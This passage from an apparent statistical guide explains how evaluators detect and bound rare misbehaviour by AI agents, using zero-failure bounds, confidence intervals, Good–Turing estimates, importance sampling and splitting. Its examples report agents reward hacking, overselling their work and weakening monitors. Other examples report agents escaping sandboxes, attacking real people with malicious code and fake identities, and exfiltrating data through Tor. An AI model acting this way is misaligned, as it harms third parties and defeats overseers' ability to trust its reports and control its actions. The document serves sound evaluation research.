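Suppose that once the loophole is closed, the agent goes back to working honestly and averages 0.5. If it had been exploiting the loophole in 5% of episodes, its average falls by 0.025, and detecting that drop takes about 394 episodes per version. At an exploit rate of 50%, it takes ten episodes per version. At 95%, the formula gives a single episode, so in practice a handful is enough. The check therefore needs the fewest episodes when the agent exploits the loophole almost every time, which is also when the spread of scores doesn't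 reveal the exploit.

The repair must not change the task for agents that solve it honestly. If it breaks a file that legitimate solutions need, honest agents will also score lower. Running a known correct solution before and after the repair can reveal this problem.

An evaluator who doesn't know where the loophole is can instead add a sentence to the prompt that forbids cheating, which also takes less work. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 played against a chess engine too strong for it to beat, with access to the files that ran the game. It hacked the game or tried to in 72% of episodes, but in only 12% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat. A large drop in the score after such a request is suspicious, because an honest agent should have little to change. An unchanged score doesn't show that the agent is honest, however, because it may cheat despite the request, as o3 sometimes did.

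An older idea is to compare the agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested this on 74 agents trained to manage simulated traffic or a simulated pandemic. One researcher labelled each agent acceptable or problematic based on how well it served the intended goal. The detectors measured how much each agent's choice of actions differed from the trusted agent's.

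The researchers scored the detectors by how often they rated a problematic agent as more unusual than an acceptable one, with 50% expected by chance. All three detectors they reported fell below 60% on at least one of the five problem sets. A detector based on the average difference reached 88.9% on one traffic problem but 45.2% on the pandemic problem. One based on the range of differences reached 88.1% on the pandemic problem but 57.1% on another traffic problem. The pandemic set had only 13 agents, so its figures are imprecise. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still difficult to tell whether an agent differs from a trusted one because it cheats or because it is better.

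### Concentration in one model

Unusual episodes can also cluster in particular tasks or models. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 episodes of a hacking exercise on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten episodes, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it.

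Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single episode. Episodes are a better unit than actions, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and counting them individually exaggerates the concentration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 episodes (21%) for Mythos 5, one of 35 for Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models combined.

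If the ten affected episodes had fallen at random among the 122, Mythos 5 would have had at least nine of them about 1 time in 3,000. The probability that any of the seven models would stand out this much by chance is no more than about 1 in 400. Comparing Mythos 5 with Sol alone gives weaker evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.02.

These calculations assume that episodes are independent, but those in this exercise were not fully so. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so one episode may have made others more likely to go wrong.

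In a number of episodes, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts, they could also account for part of the concentration. They cannot explain all of the behaviour, because AISI found that the agent acted this way even in some episodes when it had the instructions it needed.

To recreate the situation safely, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently attacked again, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Other models behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. The concentration of attacks in Mythos 5's episodes was therefore partly due to the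 model itself, but the absence of attacks by five other models in 44 episodes was weak evidence that they would behave differently. AISI (2026) considers alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably respect the limits it has been given, one of the causes of the incident.

AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and the evaluators then read the transcripts. The spread of the scores played no part in the discovery.

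The table lists the main rival explanations for each pattern and a check that helps to separate them.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spread without clear clusters | Task at the edge of ability, time limit, server fault, occasional exploit | Separate unfinished and faulty episodes, then read a random sample of the rest |
| Two clusters of scores | Early mistake, failed attempt, exploit | Read several episodes from each cluster |
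| Score above any plausible honest result | Limit set too low, faulty grader, real advance, exploit | Rerun the submission in a clean environment with the original grader |
| Unusual episodes concentrated in one task or model | Defective task, different prompts, contact between episodes, tendency of the model | Repeat the affected setup with several models and isolated episodes |
| Large gap between recorded and held-out scores in a few episodes | Missed edge case, faulty hidden test, hard-coded answers | Read the code from those episodes |
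| Lower scores after closing a loophole | Repair that blocks honest solutions, exploit | Run a known correct solution on both versions |
| High scores with almost no spread | Real skill, memorised solution, dependable exploit | Close suspected loopholes and add tasks that nobody can solve honestly |

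## How many episodes it takes to find or rule out rare misbehavior

An agent that exploits one task in a hundred shows no visible pattern in its scores, and most small evaluations of it will contain no exploits. The evaluator therefore has to work out how likely the evaluation was to catch such an agent, and how high the exploit rate could still be if no exploits were found.

### The chance of seeing at least one exploit

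Let p be the exploit rate, and suppose the episodes are independent. One episode is clean with probability 1 − p and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To reach a chance of c, the evaluator needs n = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) episodes, rounded up:

| Exploit rate | 80% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
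| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many episodes to find. If the monitor misses some exploits, the chance of detecting one in an episode is p times the monitor's sensitivity, so a monitor that catches 90% of exploits raises the number of episodes needed from 299 to 332.

Finding one exploit takes far fewer episodes than measuring how often exploits occur, and one may be enough for a developer to identify the loophole and close it.

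### What a clean result rules out

The same formula gives a limit when the evaluator has seen nothing. The *zero-failure bound* is the highest exploit rate at which n clean episodes would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 20 clean episodes, the rule gives 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%. Both are about 3% for 100 episodes and about 0.3% for 1,000.

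The 95% confidence describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not how likely the bound is to be correct for a particular agent. Suppose 90% of comparable agents use an exploit in 15% of their episodes and the rest never do. An agent with 20 clean episodes then still has a 26% chance of being an exploiter, with a rate above the bound.

A few episodes without misbehavior rule out little, even when the observed rate has dropped sharply. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to beat the best chess programs. In all 20 episodes, Astra used a chess engine that was available on the computer and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, Astra used the engine in none of five episodes.

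Five clean episodes give an upper bound of 45%, so Astra might still use the engine quite often under the new prompt. They show that the rate fell, though. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that the five episodes without the engine would be exactly the five with the definition would be 1 in 53,130. Hoang concludes that the first 20 episodes may not have been exploits at all, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

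### Zero percent of how many?

Faisal recounts that in July, OpenAI agents working on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is probably the test that the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists as declining to exploit a honeypot, or planted temptation, during difficult ExploitGym problems.

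The announcement doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages, and the bound on Astra's rate depends on it. With 100 cases the bound would be 3.0%, and with 500 it would be 0.6%. Sol must have faced at least 21 cases, because no smaller number can produce a share that rounds to 48% (10 of 21 does). If Astra faced as many cases as Sol, and the cases were independent, the bound on its rate on such tasks is at most 13.3%. With more than 200 cases, the reported 0% could also be one violation, rounded down.

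The improvement over Sol is clear whatever the number of cases was. Even with 21 cases each, a 10-to-0 split has a p-value of 0.0005.

### One exploit, or a handful

Once an evaluation has found an exploit, the zero-failure bound no longer applies. Clopper and Pearson's exact method still works, and at these low counts it is a safe choice. For 100 independent episodes it gives these 95% intervals:

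| Exploits in 100 episodes | Interval for the exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The upper limit for zero exploits is 3.6% here rather than 3.0% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the zero-failure bound allows the full 5% at the upper end. The intervals in neighbouring rows overlap so much that a difference of one or two exploits between agents is very little evidence that their true exploit rates differ.

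Differences this small decide the top of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores each agent by the share of episodes in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 4.1%, according to Faisal. If each scenario consisted of five episodes, there would be 125 per model, and 0.8% would be a single exploit. The exact confidence interval would run from 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes the Claude models' score. The nearest match to 4.1% would be five exploits, and comparing one exploit with five gives a p-value of 0.21.

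The real denominators must be more complicated, because Gray Swan gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 1/125. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so some scenarios probably have several variants. In a scenario with three variants, one exploit among the 15 episodes would add 0.27 percentage points to the average. Sol's 1.1% could be two exploits, one in a scenario with a single variant and one in a scenario with three. Astra's 0.8% could be one exploit or several.

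Running more episodes does not seem to have made the scores much more precise. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about as wide as you would expect from 140 independent episodes. The 3.3-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra falls just short of statistical significance when the uncertainty in both scores is counted, even though the Opus 5.5 interval excludes Astra's 0.8%. Gray Swan's data therefore do not show that Astra cheats less than these two Claude models. Detecting a true gap of this size with 80% power would take about 340 independent episodes per model.

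### Why repeats count for less than new scenarios

The detection formula assumes the same exploit rate in every episode. Exploits usually depend on a loophole that only some tasks have, and repeating a task without one reveals nothing. Let w be the share of tasks with a loophole that the agent would use, and a the probability that it does so in any one episode on such a task. With m episodes on each of T tasks, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is

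1 − [1 − w(1 − (1 − a)ᵐ)]ᵀ.

The inner part, 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ, is the chance of catching the exploit on a task that has the loophole. Multiplying by w gives the chance for a task drawn at random.

Compare two agents that both exploit 1% of episodes overall. One has a 1% chance on every task. The other exploits half of its episodes on 2% of tasks and none elsewhere. With 300 episodes, the chances of catching them are:

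| How the 300 episodes are spent | 1% on every task | 50% on 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 95% | 95% |
| 60 tasks, five times each | 95% | 69% |
| 20 tasks, 15 times each | 95% | 33% |

Real agents are often more like the agent in the right-hand column. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried exploits in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks. The rates for o3 also depended heavily on the task.

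An evaluator cannot determine from a clean result which column applies, because the design effect depends on the within-task correlation, which cannot be estimated when every episode has the same outcome. Suppose an agent completes 25 scenarios five times each without an exploit. The bound is 2.4% if the evaluator counts 125 episodes and 11.3% if they count 25 scenarios. The higher figure is right for new scenarios if the agent would always or never cheat in a given one, and the evaluator should report it without evidence from similar agents. Repeats help when an agent uses a loophole only occasionally. If it does so in 5% of episodes on a task, running five attempts instead of one raises the chance of catching it on that task from 5% to 23%.

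### Which models exploit more often

Evaluators can compare models when there are more exploits to count, although shared tasks complicate the comparison. For example, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the UK AI Security Institute's study of hacking tasks. It reports exploit attempts in 67 of 475 episodes for GPT-5.4 and gives percentages for the other four models. The counts below for those four assume that each also had 475 episodes. The intervals are Wilson intervals.

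| Model | Exploit attempts in 475 episodes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

All five models attempted an exploit at least once, but this is less striking than it sounds. An agent that attempts exploits in more than 0.63% of episodes has at least a 95% chance of attempting one or more in 475 independent episodes.

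GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview differ by 6.3 points, or 3.1 standard errors (p = 0.002). Sol and Mythos Preview differ by 4.8 points, or 2.5 standard errors (p = 0.014). GPT-5.4 and Sol differ by 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But five models make ten possible pairs, and each additional test increases the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires each p-value to be below 0.05/10, or 0.005, and only the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview meets that threshold.

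These tests treat all the episodes as independent, but the models presumably attempted the same tasks, perhaps several times each. Repeats make the ordinary test too optimistic about new tasks, while sharing tasks makes it too cautious. If each model attempts each task m times and the models' exploit rates have a correlation of r across tasks, the variance formula for paired comparisons shows that the two effects cancel when

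r = 1 − 1/m.

With five attempts per task, the ordinary test is therefore correct at r = 0.8. Suppose the 475 episodes were five attempts at each of 95 tasks, with a within-task correlation of 0.3 and r = 0.5. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would then fall from 3.1 standard errors to 2.6, which is no longer significant after correcting for ten pairwise comparisons. The difference between Sol and Mythos Preview would fall from 2.5 to 2.0. For a claim about these 95 tasks alone, the two differences would rise to 3.7 and 2.9 standard errors. The results for each task would be enough to settle whether the differences are significant.

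AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its exploit rate, and suggests that training methods matter more. That suggestion is plausible, but five models with intervals this wide are not enough to detect a moderate trend with capability or rule one out.

### Rates in tests and in real use

Evaluators choose difficult or tempting tasks, so the rate of misbehaviour in a test may differ from the rate in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own use of such agents. Zhang used model judges to detect two behaviours. *Overselling* means misleading the user about how complete or certain the work is, for instance by saying a set of tests has been converted after deleting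 one that failed. *Monitor evasion* means weakening checks on the agent's work without permission. Zhang counted cases as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
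| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of around 2% that Zhang's summary gives for each behaviour holds only for SWE-chat. Across all the sessions, each rate is about 1.1%, and that average depends on how many sessions came from each source. The rates in the two sources differ more than tenfold, far too much to be chance. The binomial interval for monitor evasion in SWE-chat, roughly 1.5% to 2.3%, is therefore little help in estimating the rate for another group of users. It is probably too narrow even for SWE-chat, because sessions by the same developer or on the same project are likely to resemble one another.

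Transluce's 0.0% is a much stronger result than 20 episodes with no failures. The upper limit on the true rate is 0.08% if Transluce found no cases, or 0.13% if it found one, which would also round to 0.0%.

AISI's rates of 8% to 14% are several times higher than those in SWE-chat, but the ratio does not measure how much tests exaggerate misbehavior, because AISI counted every attempted exploit in tasks that required hacking, whereas Zhang counted only severe cases of different behaviors in ordinary programming. The difference in rates is more useful for planning how many episodes to run. A 95% chance of seeing a behavior takes 149 episodes at a rate of 2%, about five times as many as at 10%, and far more at the rates in Transluce's own sessions. An audit of real use therefore has to be far larger than a test built to tempt the agent. *Importance sampling*, which oversamples risky cases and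 then corrects for the oversampling, can reduce the number of episodes needed.

Low rates also matter more in real use because agents run so many episodes. An agent with an exploit rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 exploits in a million episodes. A developer would need about three million episodes without an exploit to show with 95% confidence that the agent averages fewer than one per million.

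### Tasks outside the sample

A zero-failure bound applies to the population from which the evaluator drew the tasks. Suppose a test limits the exploit rate to b, but a share v of the agent's real work is unlike anything in the test. The agent might exploit every one of those tasks, so the overall rate could be as high as

(1 − v)b + v.

With b = 1% and v = 5%, that is nearly 6%. More episodes of the same kind reduce b but leave v unchanged.

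GPT-6 Astra's clean result on OpenAI's test did not carry over to another test, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI ran this test before the model's public release, with a language model simulating the whole environment and the filters that normally block cyber misuse switched off. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, including attacks on software that other systems depend on. On OpenAI's test, Sol had been worse by 48 points. Both results can be correct because the scenarios were different.

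A test in which isolated agents don't cheat provides no bound on how often the same agents will cheat in a team, even on the same type of task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

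The assumption of independence also fails when agents interact. One agent's early cheating can lead dozens of others to cheat, while a network in which no agent cheats early may stay clean. Observing 256 clean agents in a single connected network therefore tells an evaluator much less than observing 256 clean agents in isolation. To bound how often teams misbehave, the evaluator should count networks rather than agents.

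### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Even on familiar tasks, an agent may eventually fail in a way that nobody has seen. Developers can often fix a known exploit or prepare for it, so before releasing an agent they may care most about the *missing mass*, the probability that the next episode contains a kind of failure absent from all earlier ones. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953, now called the *Good–Turing estimate*. It is simply

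N₁/n,

where N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n episodes.

To see why this works, suppose kind j appears in an episode with probability pⱼ. The probability that it is still unseen after n episodes is (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. If each episode contains at most one kind, the expected missing mass is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ over all kinds. The probability that kind j has appeared exactly once is n·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n, is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. This is the expected missing mass after n − 1 episodes. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by the amount the nth episode is expected to reduce the missing mass.

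Suppose 500 episodes contain 12 exploits. The agent hard-coded answers in five, overwrote the test script in three, downloaded a solution in two, and used two other kinds of exploit once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/500, or 0.4%. The overall exploit rate is 2.4%, so about one future exploit in six would be of a new kind. The standard error is approximately √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here it is also 0.4%, so the true missing mass could easily be zero or three times the estimate.

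The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides misbehavior into kinds. It rises to 2.4% if each of the 12 exploits counts as its own kind, and falls to zero if all 12 count as "tampering with the evaluation". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical definition: a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it.

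A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every episode, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky stretch. To address this, Li and colleagues also construct a confidence sequence, in this case a series of upper limits that are all correct at once with 95% probability, so the developer can check after each episode and stop at any time.

Their method resembles a series of bets that the missing mass is below some value u. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money. Each episode multiplies the money by 1 + λ(u − X), where X is 1 if the episode contained a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the missing mass is u or more, these bets lose money or break even on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the missing mass has fallen below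 u.

The missing mass shrinks as testing reveals new kinds, so a bet that starts at the first episode may lose most of its money before the claim becomes true. Li and colleagues therefore split the money among bets that start at different episodes, and average over all values of λ from 0 to 1. Early failures then do not prevent later bets from succeeding.

Being able to stop at any time can require more episodes. By their formula, it takes about 470 episodes without any failure to show that the missing mass is below 1%, compared with 299 if the developer fixes the number in advance and checks once. The method can compare more favourably after some failures. On SWE-chat, it gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing bound that is valid only for a single check.

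The guarantee assumes that the episodes are independent and that their tasks come from the same distribution as the agent's real work. Li and colleagues extend the method to cases where the test tasks differ from the real work in a known way, and to automatic labels supplemented by a smaller number of reliable ones. If developers retrain the agent to fix a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier episodes came from a different agent.

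## Estimating rare misbehavior with fewer episodes

At an exploit rate of 0.1%, a sample of 4,000 episodes contains four exploits on average, with a standard deviation of two. The estimated rate then has a relative standard error of 50%, which is too large to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% reliably. Reducing this error to 10% would take about 100,000 episodes, and the evaluator would have to run all of them even though nearly all contain no exploits.

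Several techniques from physics and engineering reduce the number of episodes needed by making the rare event more common in the sample, then correcting the estimate for the change. Most of their failures come from the correction.

### Weighting episodes from an altered agent

*Importance sampling* draws episodes from an altered distribution in which exploits are common. The evaluator runs an altered agent and checks each episode for an exploit. For each exploit, the evaluator divides the probability that the original agent would have produced that exact episode by the probability that the altered one would. The average of these weights, with clean episodes counted as zero, estimates the original agent's exploit rate:

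p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ)·h(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of episode y under the original and the altered agent, and h(y) is 1 if the episode contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. The formula relies on an identity given in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Weighting by P/Q exactly cancels the effect of sampling from Q, so the estimate is right on average.

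Suppose an agent overwrites the test script in 0.08% of episodes and hard-codes its answers in 0.02%. An altered version does each 500 times as often, in 40% and 10% of episodes. Half of its episodes therefore contain an exploit, and each exploit is weighted by 1/500, so the estimate averages 0.1%, the original agent's total rate. Four episodes from the altered agent estimate that rate about as precisely as 4,000 from the original.

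Real alterations never raise every exploit's probability by the same factor, so the weights differ. The *effective sample size* measures how much this costs:

ESS = (Σw)²/Σw²,

where the sums run over the exploits in the sample. Fifty exploits with equal weights have an ESS of 50. If one of them weighs as much as the other 49 together, the ESS is about 4. The relative standard error is roughly 1/√ESS or a little less, so those 50 exploits would estimate the rate no better than four exploits from plain sampling.

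The weights are hard to control in agent evaluations because an episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and agent episodes often have many thousands of tokens. If the altered agent makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the episode's weight is about 1/21,000.

The method fails worst when the altered agent rarely misbehaves in the way the original does. Suppose the altered agent hard-codes its answers in 50% of episodes but overwrites the test script in only 0.01%. In 99% of 100-episode samples, it never overwrites the script, and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1%, a single overwritten script has a weight of 8 and pushes the estimate above 8%. The average over many samples is still correct, but an evaluator has only one sample. If that sample contains no overwritten script, the effective sample size doesn't reveal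 the problem, because all the observed exploits have equal weights.

The method can work well for single responses to a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created unsafe versions of a model and used them to match the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities near 0.01% from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 responses drawn by plain sampling would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

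### Reasoning prefixes as an early warning

Researchers at EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for reward hacking in a model that was still learning it. They generated 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of some of these exploits. At several checkpoints, they started the model's reasoning with a few words from a related model that already exploited such problems, then let it finish. They weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write those opening words itself, relative to the related model.

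They also measured the exploit rate by plain sampling:

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. The measured rate at that checkpoint is based on only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of its confidence interval is thousands of times higher than the estimate. Later estimates exceed 100%, which is possible because the formula does not cap the average of the weights at 1.

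The early estimates failed because all the prefixes led the model to reason about exploiting, while its early exploits often came without such reasoning. In plain sampling at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits included no such reasoning and looked like accidents. By checkpoint 44, that share had dropped to 17%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the rate would later pass 10%. By about the 14th training step, all six kinds that passed 10% had steeper slopes than any of the ten cases that did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the related model, wrote the opening words, the predictions were no better than chance.

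For four of the more complicated kinds of exploit, plain sampling found nothing before checkpoint 25. The estimate for these exploits rose from about two in a trillion at checkpoint 1 to 0.007% at checkpoint 6, then fell to 0.000009% at checkpoint 15 before rising again, so it gave some warning, but a noisy one. The prediction task was also easy, because most of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. A laboratory would want to know which of several similar reinforcement learning runs will go wrong, and EleutherAI did not test that.

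### Splitting a rare event into milestones

*Splitting*, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951, divides the path to the rare event into stages without changing the agent. Suppose that to rig a test, an agent has to find the test script, change it, and submit its work without restoring the original. If it completes each stage in 10% of the episodes that reach it, the exploit rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

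The evaluator runs n episodes from the start and saves the state of each one that reaches the first milestone. The next n episodes start from these saved states, and a third set starts from the states saved at the second milestone. Multiplying the shares of episodes that succeed at each stage gives an estimate of the exploit rate. With each share at 0.1, its relative variance is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n, and the relative variance of the product is approximately the sum of the three, 27/n. For a 50% relative error, 27/n must equal 0.5², so n = 108. The three stages take 324 episodes in total, a twelfth of what plain sampling needs for the same error, and episodes in the later stages are shorter because they start partway through.

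This calculation assumes that the evaluator can restart an episode exactly where it stopped. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies splitting to simulated networks and requires a simulator that can resume from a complete saved state with fresh, independent randomness. Reusing the old seed could replay the first continuation. For an agent, the saved state includes the files, the running processes and the whole conversation.

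The saved states also have to be numerous and varied enough. If 10% of 108 episodes reach the first milestone, there are only about 11 saved states, and each is restarted about ten times. If some states are much more likely than others to lead to the next milestone, the restarts are correlated, as with repeated episodes on one task. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the relative error of the final estimate from 50% to roughly 80%.

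Splitting measures only misbehavior that passes through the milestones the evaluator chose. An agent that hard-codes its answers doesn't need to touch the test script, so it would exploit the task without reaching any of these milestones.

A variant called *weighted ensemble* does not use fixed milestones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many partial responses at regular intervals and group them by a signal of how close they seem to the rare event. They copy responses in small groups, drop some from large ones, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased even if the signal is useless, because the original model generates every token.

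With a poor signal, the method can need more samples than plain sampling. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method, which took its signal from the model's internal activations, was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. The method needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling when the signal was the toxicity score of the unfinished story, and more than five times as many when the groups were random. Even with the best version, estimates from 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true rate.

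The more practical advantage for evaluators is that the samples remain valid if the definition of misbehavior changes, as definitions of reward hacking often do. In another test, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity after sampling. Two methods based on altered distributions then underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while the versions of weighted ensemble that used internal activations were within about 2%.

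### What a clean record from checkpoints proves

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often prepare the milestone states themselves instead of waiting for the agent to reach them. They start the agent at each milestone a few times, and the record is clean if it fails every time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves what a clean record implies about an agent that keeps trying, which depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

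The example uses the numbers from a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, with four milestones and ten failed tries at each, where a try is one attempt at one milestone. If the agent's success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, the chance of all 40 tries failing would be 2.5%. At that rate, the agent would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 runs. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing within B tries is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, because four straight successes can end at any of B − 3 points. With 97.5% confidence, the agent's chance of finishing is therefore below 1% for up to 169 tries, and a computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185.

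If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record covers only ten tries. The agent then needs four successes in order, but failures can come between them. If each try has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of getting all four within 11 tries is above 1%.

The gap widens for longer campaigns. To keep the risk below 0.01% over a million tries, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures in the audit if the agent always starts over, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the tolerated risk is small, no valid audit can do substantially better, and that the best audits divide tries equally among the milestones that remain hard to get past. Files usually remain after an agent makes a mistake, so an evaluator should assume the agent keeps its progress unless the environment resets after every failure.

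These guarantees assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The audit does not test this assumption. Suppose that some hidden condition, such as a password the agent may or may not find, holds in 10% of campaigns, and that the agent passes every milestone when it holds and none when it doesn't. Each milestone, tested in a fresh campaign, has a success rate of 10%. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 1%, but the agent passes both in 10% of campaigns. The proof also assumes that there are no shortcuts past a milestone, but an agent looking for an exploit is looking for such shortcuts.

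### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

Evaluators can also save episodes by forecasting beyond the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a test set was to produce a harmful response. In some cases they did this by sampling many responses to each prompt, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*. They then used only the prompts with the highest probabilities to extrapolate to the far larger number of prompts the model would receive after release, for example from 1,000 to 100,000.

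The observed trend is a power law. If p_max is the highest probability of a harmful response among n prompts, −ln p_max shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful response once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln p_max falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the trend gives 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, so the riskiest prompts in those sets would produce harmful responses about 0.2% and 1.7% of the time.

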